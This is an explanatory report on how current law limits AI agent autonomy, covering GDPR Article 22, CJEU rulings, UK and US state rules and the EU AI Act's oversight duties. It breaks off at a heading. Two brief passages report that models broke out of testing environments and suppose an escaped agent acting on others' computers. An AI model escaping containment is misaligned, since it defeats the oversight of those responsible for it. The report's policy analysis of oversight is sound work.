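# Binding limits on AI autonomy: what current law, standards and policy require

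## What the claim says and what counts as a binding limit

The autonomy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits has little autonomy, while an AI agent has more because it pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as software, accounts or machines. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes a system launched by the insurer Allianz in which seven specialised agents gather evidence and work together on a single claim for spoiled food. The UK regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications coordinate their work through the DRCF.

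A binding limit is a rule that restricts what an AI system may do or what people may use it for. The rule names who must comply, and an authority or court can enforce it. A company's voluntary promise does not usually qualify, since the company can withdraw it. A regulator's advice does not qualify either.

Many people believe there are no effective limits on what AI systems may do on their own. This claim can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

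### Three versions of the claim

Taken literally, the claim is that no binding limits exist (the absence claim). A narrower version is that limits exist but do not cover the most capable AI agents (the coverage claim). A third version is that the rules cover these agents but do not work, because people ignore them or cannot carry them out (the effectiveness claim).

Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, made several appeals in 2026 that people could cite for any of the three, though his own words are fairly specific. When he opened a session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September, he asked where the action on AI governance was and called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety and security (*HRC63*, 2026). He wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to come together around "agreed red lines", with independent verification. The Next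 Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) explains that these lines would mark what the technology should never be permitted to do. The phrase "binding rules" is not in the transcript but comes from the UN News summary, which Global Issues reposted as *AI* (2026).

Türk said that an agreement among states was missing. He did not say that there was no law, and in the same passage he welcomed steps by the European Commission on platform accountability and by South Korea on AI governance.

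A week later Türk published a more detailed open letter. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he wanted states to require companies to report serious incidents involving agents, and an independent body with the power to investigate those incidents at once and with full access. He also wanted technically competent outsiders to verify what agents can do, and he opposed legal personality for AI systems so that identifiable humans would remain responsible for agents' acts. Two days before the letter, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed outside evaluation of models and more coordination among companies and governments, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Türk welcomed this but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential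 risks’* (2026) reports. By 19 November he was describing the way people govern AI as almost medieval, according to the headline of Euronews' *BM insan hakları şefi Türk* (2026).

Most of this supports the coverage claim. Türk's letter focuses on agents that work with little or no human supervision, and on the few companies that build the most advanced models. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration of 27 March 2026 signed by AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government, takes a similar position. Its signatories warn that the "current gap in governance is becoming a crisis", which implies that some governance already exists around the gap.

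A UN finding also counts against the absence claim. ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* describes a report by the Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which found that states are moving from voluntary guidelines towards binding legislation. The group added that the rules remain fragmented, lack agreed definitions and carry broad exceptions. A critic who accepts that the legislation exists can still object strongly to the exceptions.

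Some regulators also see gaps. In April 2026 the DRCF wrote that problems with AI agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). One reason is that a single agent can fall under several bodies of law at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* argues that this exposes gaps that sector-by-sector regulation was never meant to handle.

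The effectiveness claim concerns organisation more than legal coverage. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, cite work by Schmitz and colleagues on agents in public bodies. Oversight there relies on occasional approvals and on compliance units that each monitor their own area, while an agent works continuously and across departments. An office can follow its approval procedure exactly and still miss most of what the agent does. Whether this happens, and how often, is an empirical question that reading statutes cannot settle.

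The usual reply to all three versions is that existing law already applies. The four UK regulators agree in the DRCF paper that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes", and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to obey the law. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) gives the example of UK consumer protection law, which covers a trader's conduct whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. The competition regulator can fine a trader up to 10% of global annual turnover. In the European Union, the official help desk for the AI Act considers that the Act's risk categories apply to agents much as they do to other AI systems, though the European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

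This refutes the absence claim in its literal form, at least for UK consumer law. It is a much weaker argument against the other two claims, because a law can apply to an agent without restricting the agent's autonomy or being obeyed. Showing that existing law applies is therefore not enough to show that it suffices. The regulators do not claim otherwise. Their paper carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy, and within two weeks of publishing it the same forum was writing about oversight falling behind.

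### Autonomy and the power to change things

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what a system is capable of and the setting in which it works. The same model can draft an email and wait for its user, or draft the email and send it. Because autonomy doesn't simply rise with capability, legislators can restrict it without holding back the technology.

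Safin and Balta distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect, and they divide agency into five levels. At the first level, the system only reasons over text it is given. At the second, it can use safe local tools, and at the third, it can read outside sources without altering them. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft or creating a pending record. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or an entry in an authoritative register.

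Their "autonomous monitor" shows why the distinction matters. It scans new legislation around the clock, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard, without anyone approving any of these steps. It is almost fully autonomous, but it can do little direct harm because it cannot alter any official record. A wrong briefing can still mislead an official who relies on it, and a monitor that reads personal files raises privacy questions. By contrast, a system that updates records or sends formal notices whenever an official tells it to has almost no autonomy but could do a lot of damage.

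Safin and Balta also argue that the two dimensions constrain each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch its errors, so the less it should be able to change. They sketch this relationship but give no measurements to support it. Their point about reversibility doesn't need measurements, because whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself. A payment is no easier to recover when a supervisor has approved it.

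For autonomy itself, the DRCF paper offers a scale of five levels, which draws on the work of Feng and colleagues.

| Level | What the system does | What remains with people |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Performs one task on request, such as summarising a document | Every decision |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools, proposes the next move | Carrying out the proposal |
| Operator | Completes a bounded task from start to finish, such as submitting an expense claim | Authorising the task and receiving the report |
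| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting | Approving high-impact decisions |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself | Safety controls such as a kill switch or a budget limit |

The scale is useful for describing products, but it mixes the two dimensions, because each step up adds memory, tools and resources as well as independence. The legislation monitor doesn't fit on it, since it needs as little help as an autonomous actor but changes about as much as a tool. The names can also be confusing. The regulators use "operator" for a fairly independent machine, while Feng and colleagues use it for the human user at the lowest level of autonomy. As autonomy rises, their user's role shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

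In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and called the top two levels largely theoretical. By September, as Global Issues notes, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that some of their models had broken out of testing environments. These events happened in tests, so they do not contradict the regulators' statement about deployments, but they suggest that the top levels were largely theoretical partly because people had chosen not to deploy systems with that much autonomy.

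A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when nobody approves the action or can step in before it takes effect. Feng's approver is a human in the loop, and Feng's observer is a human on the loop.

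These terms fit single actions better than whole systems, because an agent may need consent to send money but not to read a file. Speed matters too. The UK regulators point out that an agent might compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for the user to follow. That user is nominally on the loop, but the payment goes through before they can see what the agent is doing.

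### Six forms of limit and a test for them

Lawmakers can limit an autonomous system in six ways. They can ban a use, as the EU AI Act does with certain kinds of harmful manipulation. They can require a licence, so that an authority examines the system before it is used and may refuse it. They can require an approval gate, where the system must stop and wait for a person's consent. They can impose a duty to allow intervention, which obliges someone to provide a way of overriding the system, such as a stop function that halts it while it is running. They can cap the size or speed of actions, such as how much an agent may spend or how many records it may change in an hour. Finally, they can impose liability afterwards, which leaves the system free to act but makes someone legally responsible for the harm.

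An approval gate directly lowers an AI system's autonomy. A cap limits how much change the system can make without reducing its autonomy. Liability influences the system only by making whoever expects to be held liable more cautious.

Approval gates also vary in strength, depending on who decides when the system stops. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent pauses if it judges that it should not go on alone. Escalation is convenient because people see only the difficult cases, but it makes the limit depend on the judgement of the system it is meant to restrict, so an agent that is confident but wrong will not stop.

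Most of these devices exist as engineering features already. The DRCF paper mentions human approval steps, spending limits and kill switches as common safety controls. A spending limit that a company sets for its own agent, and can raise the next morning, is not a binding limit. To tell the difference, one can put five questions to any supposed rule:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. Which act does it restrict?
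3. What triggers it?
4. Who enforces it?
5. What does a breach cost?

Reed Smith's account of UK consumer law covers all five questions. The law binds traders, restricts practices such as misleading customers, and applies when a trader deals with a consumer. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces it, and a breach can cost a trader a tenth of its worldwide turnover. The law is therefore binding, but nothing in that account requires a trader to have a person approve what the AI agent does. The questions about which acts a law restricts and when it applies matter as much as the penalty, because a severe law may restrict something other than autonomy.

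By contrast, the UK regulators' recommendation that clear thresholds should determine when an agent must seek human approval describes exactly the right act, but it doesn't specify who must set the thresholds or any penalty for failing to. Türk's proposal on incident reports falls in between. It identifies the companies that would have the duty and calls for an investigator, but in The Tribune's account he names no penalty and says only that states should hold companies accountable.

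### The benefits office

An imaginary case makes it easier to compare rules from different fields. A public benefits office pays income support to people who could not cover their rent without it. It has bought an AI agent from a private supplier. The agent reads claimants' files, compares them with employment and bank records, and looks for signs that someone no longer qualifies. When it finds enough signs, it can suspend the claimant's payments. A caseworker can see the day's suspensions on a dashboard and lift any of them.

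This agent is an operator on the UK regulators' scale because it completes a bounded task once the office has authorised it. The caseworker is on the loop, but would be in the loop if the office had set the agent up to prepare a pending suspension and wait for a signature. It is harder to say how much the agent can change. Lifting a suspension takes a few seconds in the payment system, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent and could be evicted, which correcting the record would not reverse.

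The UN human rights office counts welfare administration among the high-risk areas for AI, in a report that CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises. The office advises states not to deploy certain systems, or to prohibit specific uses, where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. It also warns that AI often enters public administration through contracts with private companies, under procurement rules that may lack binding human rights standards.

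The five questions apply to this example as follows. Does the law bind the office, the supplier, the caseworker, or several of them? Does it restrict the suspension, or only the use of personal data leading up to it? Does the rule apply because the decision affects someone's income, because no person took part in it, or because the software belongs to a regulated category? Who could order the office to switch the agent off, and would that authority learn of the problem without a complaint? If the office breaks the rule, does it pay a fine, owe the claimant compensation, or only have to make the decision again?

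### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes and treaties are the right evidence for the absence claim and for much of the coverage claim, but they show only what the law requires, not whether people comply. Technical standards set out what engineers have agreed a safe system should be able to do, such as halt without causing further harm, but a given product may not conform. Experiments on human overseers can isolate a cause, for instance whether people approve a machine's wrong answers more readily when they are short of time. However, a volunteer in a laboratory may behave differently from a caseworker with two hundred files. Case records of automated systems that did harm come from real offices and often describe in detail how the safeguards failed. They are a poor guide to how often safeguards fail, because failures that somebody prevented rarely leave a public record. Observing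 AI agents in use can show how often people approve, interrupt or simply let the agent run. These figures apply only to the products and users measured, and if the company that sells the agent collected them, it also chose what to count.

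## Laws on automated decisions about people

France restricted automated decisions about people in its data protection law of January 1978, long before anyone built an AI agent. A court ruling that assessed someone's behaviour could not rest, even in part, on automated processing that produced a profile of their personality. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision.

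In 1995 the milder rule went into Article 15 of the European data protection directive, which member states had to write into their own law. The French statute barred any decision based solely on such a profile, while the directive required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to such a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly across the EU, also frames the rule as a right, in Article 22.

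### The terms of Article 22

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the article applies only if a decision has been made about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

"Solely" is the easiest condition for organisations to design around, because Article 22 does not apply once a person takes a real part in the decision, however much of the work was automated. The GDPR does not define how large that part must be. European data protection authorities do not accept a signature alone and look for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the outcome.

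A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or withdrawing a benefit that the law grants. A loan refusal is the standard example of a decision with a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation has neither effect. Whether the article applies does not depend on how advanced the software is. It can cover a twenty-year-old scoring formula, but it does not cover a highly autonomous agent that rewrites a company's code, because that agent makes no decision about a person.

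An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not list. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

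When no exception applies, Article 22 works much like an approval gate, because the organisation must involve a person in the decision before it takes effect. When the contract or consent exception applies, there is only a right to human intervention, which obliges the organisation to provide a person when someone asks. That may be well after the machine has acted.

### When a score counts as the decision

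Many automated systems produce a number that someone else uses to make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and passes the score to lenders. It argued that it decided nothing, because any harm came from the lender's independent decision. The Court rejected this argument, the National Law Review reports.

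According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so that it can include calculating a score. The credit agency itself makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to start, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The Court's main worry was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a person could lose a loan because of a machine's output without either organisation having to comply with Article 22. The refusal is arguably not solely automated, because a clerk at the bank takes part in it, and the agency's fully automated calculation would count only as preparation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes passages that describe this gap as a risk of circumvention.

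SCHUFA therefore weakens the common defence that an AI system only makes recommendations. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. A company that scores job applicants or tenants for its clients could have the same duty.

The ruling's reach is less certain because it rests on a finding of fact. Verfassungsblog notes that the CJEU relied on the referring German court's description of lenders' behaviour, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court set no percentage, so a score that lenders ignore a third of the time might or might not qualify. A claimant would need evidence about lenders' habits that outsiders rarely have. The judgment also did not outlaw credit scoring. According to Michalsons, the case went back to the administrative court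 in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows it.

### What the person is entitled to know

In the case behind the CJEU's next major ruling, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating firm, had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a court found that the firm had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the CJEU what the firm had to do in practice.

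On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority, adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

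The firm does not have to publish its algorithm, and the code would not help most customers. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. Business secrecy is not a complete defence. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that secrecy does not stop the firm from giving the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

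These requirements make automation more demanding to run, because "actually applied" seems to exclude a general leaflet about how scores work, but they do not reduce what a machine may decide. The owner of a fixed formula can describe it once, since it treats every file the same way. But an AI agent may consult different records in a different order for each person, and its owner could hardly reconstruct the procedure in a single case without a log made at the time.

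### A prohibition or a right to be claimed

The change of wording in 1995 left it unclear whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that each person must claim. This matters more for autonomy than any single exception. Under a prohibition, an organisation needs an exception before it switches the system on, whereas under a right it may automate freely and deal with whoever objects.

The text of the GDPR offers support for the second reading. Article 22 grants "the right not to be subject to" a decision, and it appears in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. Under Article 9, by contrast, the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited". One could reasonably infer from this difference in wording that legislators did not intend Article 22 as a ban.

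The exceptions, however, suggest that the main right applies even if the person does not invoke it. Requiring explicit consent would make little sense if silence already allowed the organisation to go ahead. It would also be odd for the main right to be only a right to ask for human intervention, since people are given that same right in cases where the main right does not apply.

The National Law Review describes the article as a prohibition. In SCHUFA, the CJEU likewise called it a prohibition in principle and said that a person does not need to invoke its infringement individually. The Court used this statement as a step in its reasoning, although an opponent could call it a side remark because the referring court had not asked that question directly. An organisation in the EU would be taking a considerable risk if it assumed that the article applies only when a person invokes it.

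The practical difference is largest for people who don't know that a decision about them was automated, because they will not know to claim a right against it.

### The benefits office with and without a reviewer

Suppose first that nobody at the imaginary benefits office reviews a suspension before it takes effect. The caseworker can lift the suspension later but takes no part in the decision to impose it, so the agent's decision is solely automated. The decision also has a legal effect, because it stops a payment the claimant is legally entitled to.

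The office now needs an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR. The contract exception doesn't apply, because the office has no contract with the claimant for income support. Consent is unlikely to work either, because people must give it freely and a claimant who needs the money for rent cannot realistically refuse. The remaining exception is a law that authorises the agent to suspend payments, with suitable safeguards. Without such a law, the office breaches Article 22 the first time the agent suspends a payment, even if nobody complains.

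If there is such a law, the office may let the agent act alone. A government can therefore lift the Article 22 limit for its own departments, provided that its parliament agrees and the safeguards are adequate. The person then has whatever protection the authorising law contains, and the question becomes whether reversing a decision a week later is a suitable safeguard for someone who may already have missed a rent payment.

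Now suppose that the agent only prepares each suspension and a caseworker must sign it, and she signs every one. Formally, there is a human in the loop and the article does not apply. A claimant can reply that the caseworker's involvement is not meaningful, so the decision is still solely automated. Relying on SCHUFA, the claimant can also argue that the office draws so strongly on the agent's finding that the finding is itself the decision.

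The first reply seems safer. SCHUFA concerned three parties, and the Court was closing a gap between an agency and a bank. That gap is smaller in the benefits office, where a single body runs the agent and employs the caseworker. But the first reply depends on proof. A perfect approval record is suspicious but not conclusive, because a careful reviewer would also approve every finding if all of them were accurate. An authority would have to ask how long she spent on each file, whether she could see the employment and bank records, and whether she was free to refuse. Experiments on human overseers can help estimate how often such review fails, but the legal question is about this caseworker.

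The signature also makes the breach harder to discover, because a claimant who sees a caseworker's name on the letter has no reason to suspect that a machine made the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR binds the office as the body that determines how personal data are used. It could also bind the supplier if the supplier ran the scoring itself rather than just selling the software. The article restricts the suspension because of the suspension's effect and because no person was involved. A data protection authority can investigate without waiting for a complaint and can order the office to stop. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, but member states may exempt public bodies from fines. In some countries, therefore, the office would face only an order and claims for compensation.

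### Changes in the United Kingdom and the EU

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the article with rules that generally let an organisation fully automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them make representations, provides human intervention and allows them to contest the result. Restrictions close to the old ones remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which is clearer than the EU text.

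If a file contains no sensitive data, the benefits office's agent may now suspend payments first, and the office must provide a person afterwards instead of beforehand. If the file includes information about the claimant's health, as it often will with income support, the stricter rules apply. The UK has in effect replaced a limit on when a system may act alone with a duty to correct its mistakes.

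In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change as part of its data omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have allowed significant decisions based solely on automated processing only in the three excepted cases, which would have largely settled the dispute over whether the rule is a prohibition or a right. It would also have widened the contract exception, so that a company could rely on it even where a person could have made the decision. At present, the exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract, so a claimant can argue that the company did not need to automate it.

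Member states seem to have rejected the idea early. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the proposal, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, had removed the changes to Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the removal but warned about other parts of the package.

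The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises changes on the definition of personal data, scientific research, cookies and incident reports, but does not mention automated decisions. This is consistent with the March deletion but does not prove it, since the summary may be incomplete. In June, a joint draft report by two Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

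Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. Only then can the two institutions negotiate. The similarly named AI omnibus, which amends the AI Act, is a separate law that the EU adopted in June 2026.

Changes to data access requests, a less visible part of the data omnibus, may matter as much. People usually obtain the explanation that Dun & Bradstreet guarantees by asking for access to their data, and the Council wants to make it easier for organisations to deal with requests they consider unfounded or excessive. The Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study that Muna Turki reported on netzpolitik.org on 17 November. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights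 at work. If such requests become easier to refuse, Article 22 could become harder to enforce even if its wording stays the same.

### Rules in US states

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, and states have mostly legislated for particular kinds of decision. California has the most detailed rules. Its privacy regulator's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use such technology must start giving people notice before using it, explaining its use on request and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out.

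The regulations describe human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must examine it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The caseworker who signs everything would probably fail the second requirement. But the regulations apply only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $26.6 million or buying, selling or sharing data about 100,000 consumers or households, so they do not cover a public benefits office. And because the right is an opt-out, people have to claim it.

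California's rule on medical necessity, in force since January 2025, is stricter. A health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care because it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide that. The rule applies whether or not the decision was "solely" automated, so an insurer cannot avoid it by having a clerk take part. The insurer can still give the clinician a software recommendation, which a hurried clinician may simply accept.

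Colorado legislators passed a broader law in 2024 on AI systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. In 2025, they delayed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text may not be what binds companies there now.

A California bill, SB 947, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the system was the primary evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. Employees could also find out whether their employer had used AI and ask to see the data behind the decision.

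SB 947 passed the California Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to a Senate press release. By 3 September 2026 the bill was with Governor Gavin Newsom, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) still described its duties as ones that employers "could soon face". It is a binding limit only if it has since become law. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier version that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to notice duties that would cover even harmless tools and to restrictions he considered too broad.

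Under Article 22, an employer that adds a reviewer can argue that the article no longer applies, whereas under SB 947, heavy reliance on the system would create the duty to review. The word "corroborate" in SB 947 suggests that the reviewer must find some support for the dismissal beyond the system's output.

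## The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR, like most of the American state laws, applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies earlier, when a company puts an AI system on the market or an organisation starts to use one. It regulates the system as a product that must be safe, much as EU law regulates lifts and toys. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the AI omnibus's amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new wording alongside the old.

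### How a system comes under the Act

The Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so both a tool that ranks CVs on request and a largely independent agent can qualify. Most duties also depend on whether the Act bans the system's use, classes it as high-risk, or regulates the general-purpose model it runs on.

Article 5 bans harmful manipulation, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in education. These bans apply regardless of how independently the system acts, so such social scoring is illegal whether an official requests each score or an agent produces them continuously.

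Two other bans do take account of the human role. Nobody may use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, but investigators may use it to support their own assessment if that assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime. Police may use live facial recognition or similar biometric identification in public spaces only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and only with prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but must stop at once and delete the results if authorisation is refused. They also may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. Few other provisions in the Act restrict autonomy as directly as this combination of required authorisation and a ban on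 solely automated decisions.

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration.

A provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only carries out a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

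Classification therefore depends mainly on what a system is for, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common kinds of agent to the rules they trigger. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk, even if it waits for approval at every step. An agent that writes, tests and deploys software is not high-risk, even if nobody supervises it, and mainly has to comply with transparency rules and, for some products, cybersecurity law.

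When the Commission considers adding uses to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to weigh how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. These factors are close to the two dimensions that Safin and Balta distinguish. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, which do not include software development.

Intended use is also hard to determine for an agent that can do many things. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says it is unsettled whether a provider can keep an agent out of the high-risk class by describing its purpose differently. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would make this harder. According to the paper, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.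 A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible.

The draft guidelines also address a problem that arises under Article 22 of the GDPR, where a human only formally makes the decision. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the classification of an employment system depends on its actual influence on the decision, so having a human formally decide does not necessarily take the system out of the high-risk class. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft in November.

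There is little evidence on how often classification fails. In a study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts working with the appliedAI Initiative examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The study dates from March 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so its figure is not a reliable estimate for the final text. Some uses are still hard to classify. An agent that trains a company's staff on the job would be high-risk if it counted as part of a vocational training institution, but it is unclear whether it does. An agent that analyses leases might become high-risk once its analysis serves as evidence in court.

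The Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private company. The exclusion requires exclusive use, so a surveillance system that an army shares with a civilian police force is still covered when the police use it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer whose agent broke out of a test could try to rely on this exemption, although the argument seems weaker once the agent is acting on other people's computers.

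### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a provider must make possible, but only if the system is classed as high-risk. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or do both.

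Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. If an agent takes hundreds of steps, a report at the end is unlikely to meet this requirement.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, but need not show that awareness leads them to catch more errors.

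Point (c) requires overseers to be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A risk score with no indication of what produced it would make this difficult.

Under point (d), an overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A person can disregard a recommendation without technical help, but can reverse an action only if its effects can be undone.

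Under point (e), an overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then stop in a safe state, meaning that people can leave it alone without causing further harm. A lift, for example, might stop at the nearest floor and open its doors. The right stopping point is less obvious for an agent that has made six of ten linked payments, and Article 14 does not specify one. European standards still in preparation should add detail.

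The five points in Article 14(4) all describe what a person must be able to do. None requires the person to do anything before the system acts, so a provider can comply with a human on the loop. Among the six forms of limit, Article 14(4) is therefore a duty to allow intervention rather than an approval gate.

Article 14(5) sets a binding limit on the use of remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must show who those people were. Article 14(5) is much stricter than Article 14(4) because it requires two human decisions before the organisation can act.

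The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. A separate rule in Article 26 prohibits police from taking decisions that harm a person's legal position based solely on a match from recorded footage.

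### The duties of deployers

Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions when using and monitoring the system, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules).

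Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties leave a serious gap, because providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but deployers don't have to put those measures into practice. They read the duty to follow instructions as not clearly extending to setting up complex oversight, and the duty to monitor as requiring only passive observation. An office could buy a system with an excellent stop function, assign a trained employee to oversee it, and do little else.

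The text gives deployers less freedom than this suggests. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the human oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure they use the system according to those instructions. Article 26(3) also preserves their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense if implementation is optional. A deployer that ignored a clearly specified measure would risk a fine.

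The deployer's duty is only as demanding as the provider's instructions. If the provider specifies weekly human review of the agent's activity, a deployer that carries it out has followed the instructions, and the remaining question is whether the provider's design satisfied Article 14. The provider also has a commercial reason to keep oversight measures light. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight is costly and can undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works on its own.

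### Whether an agent can comply

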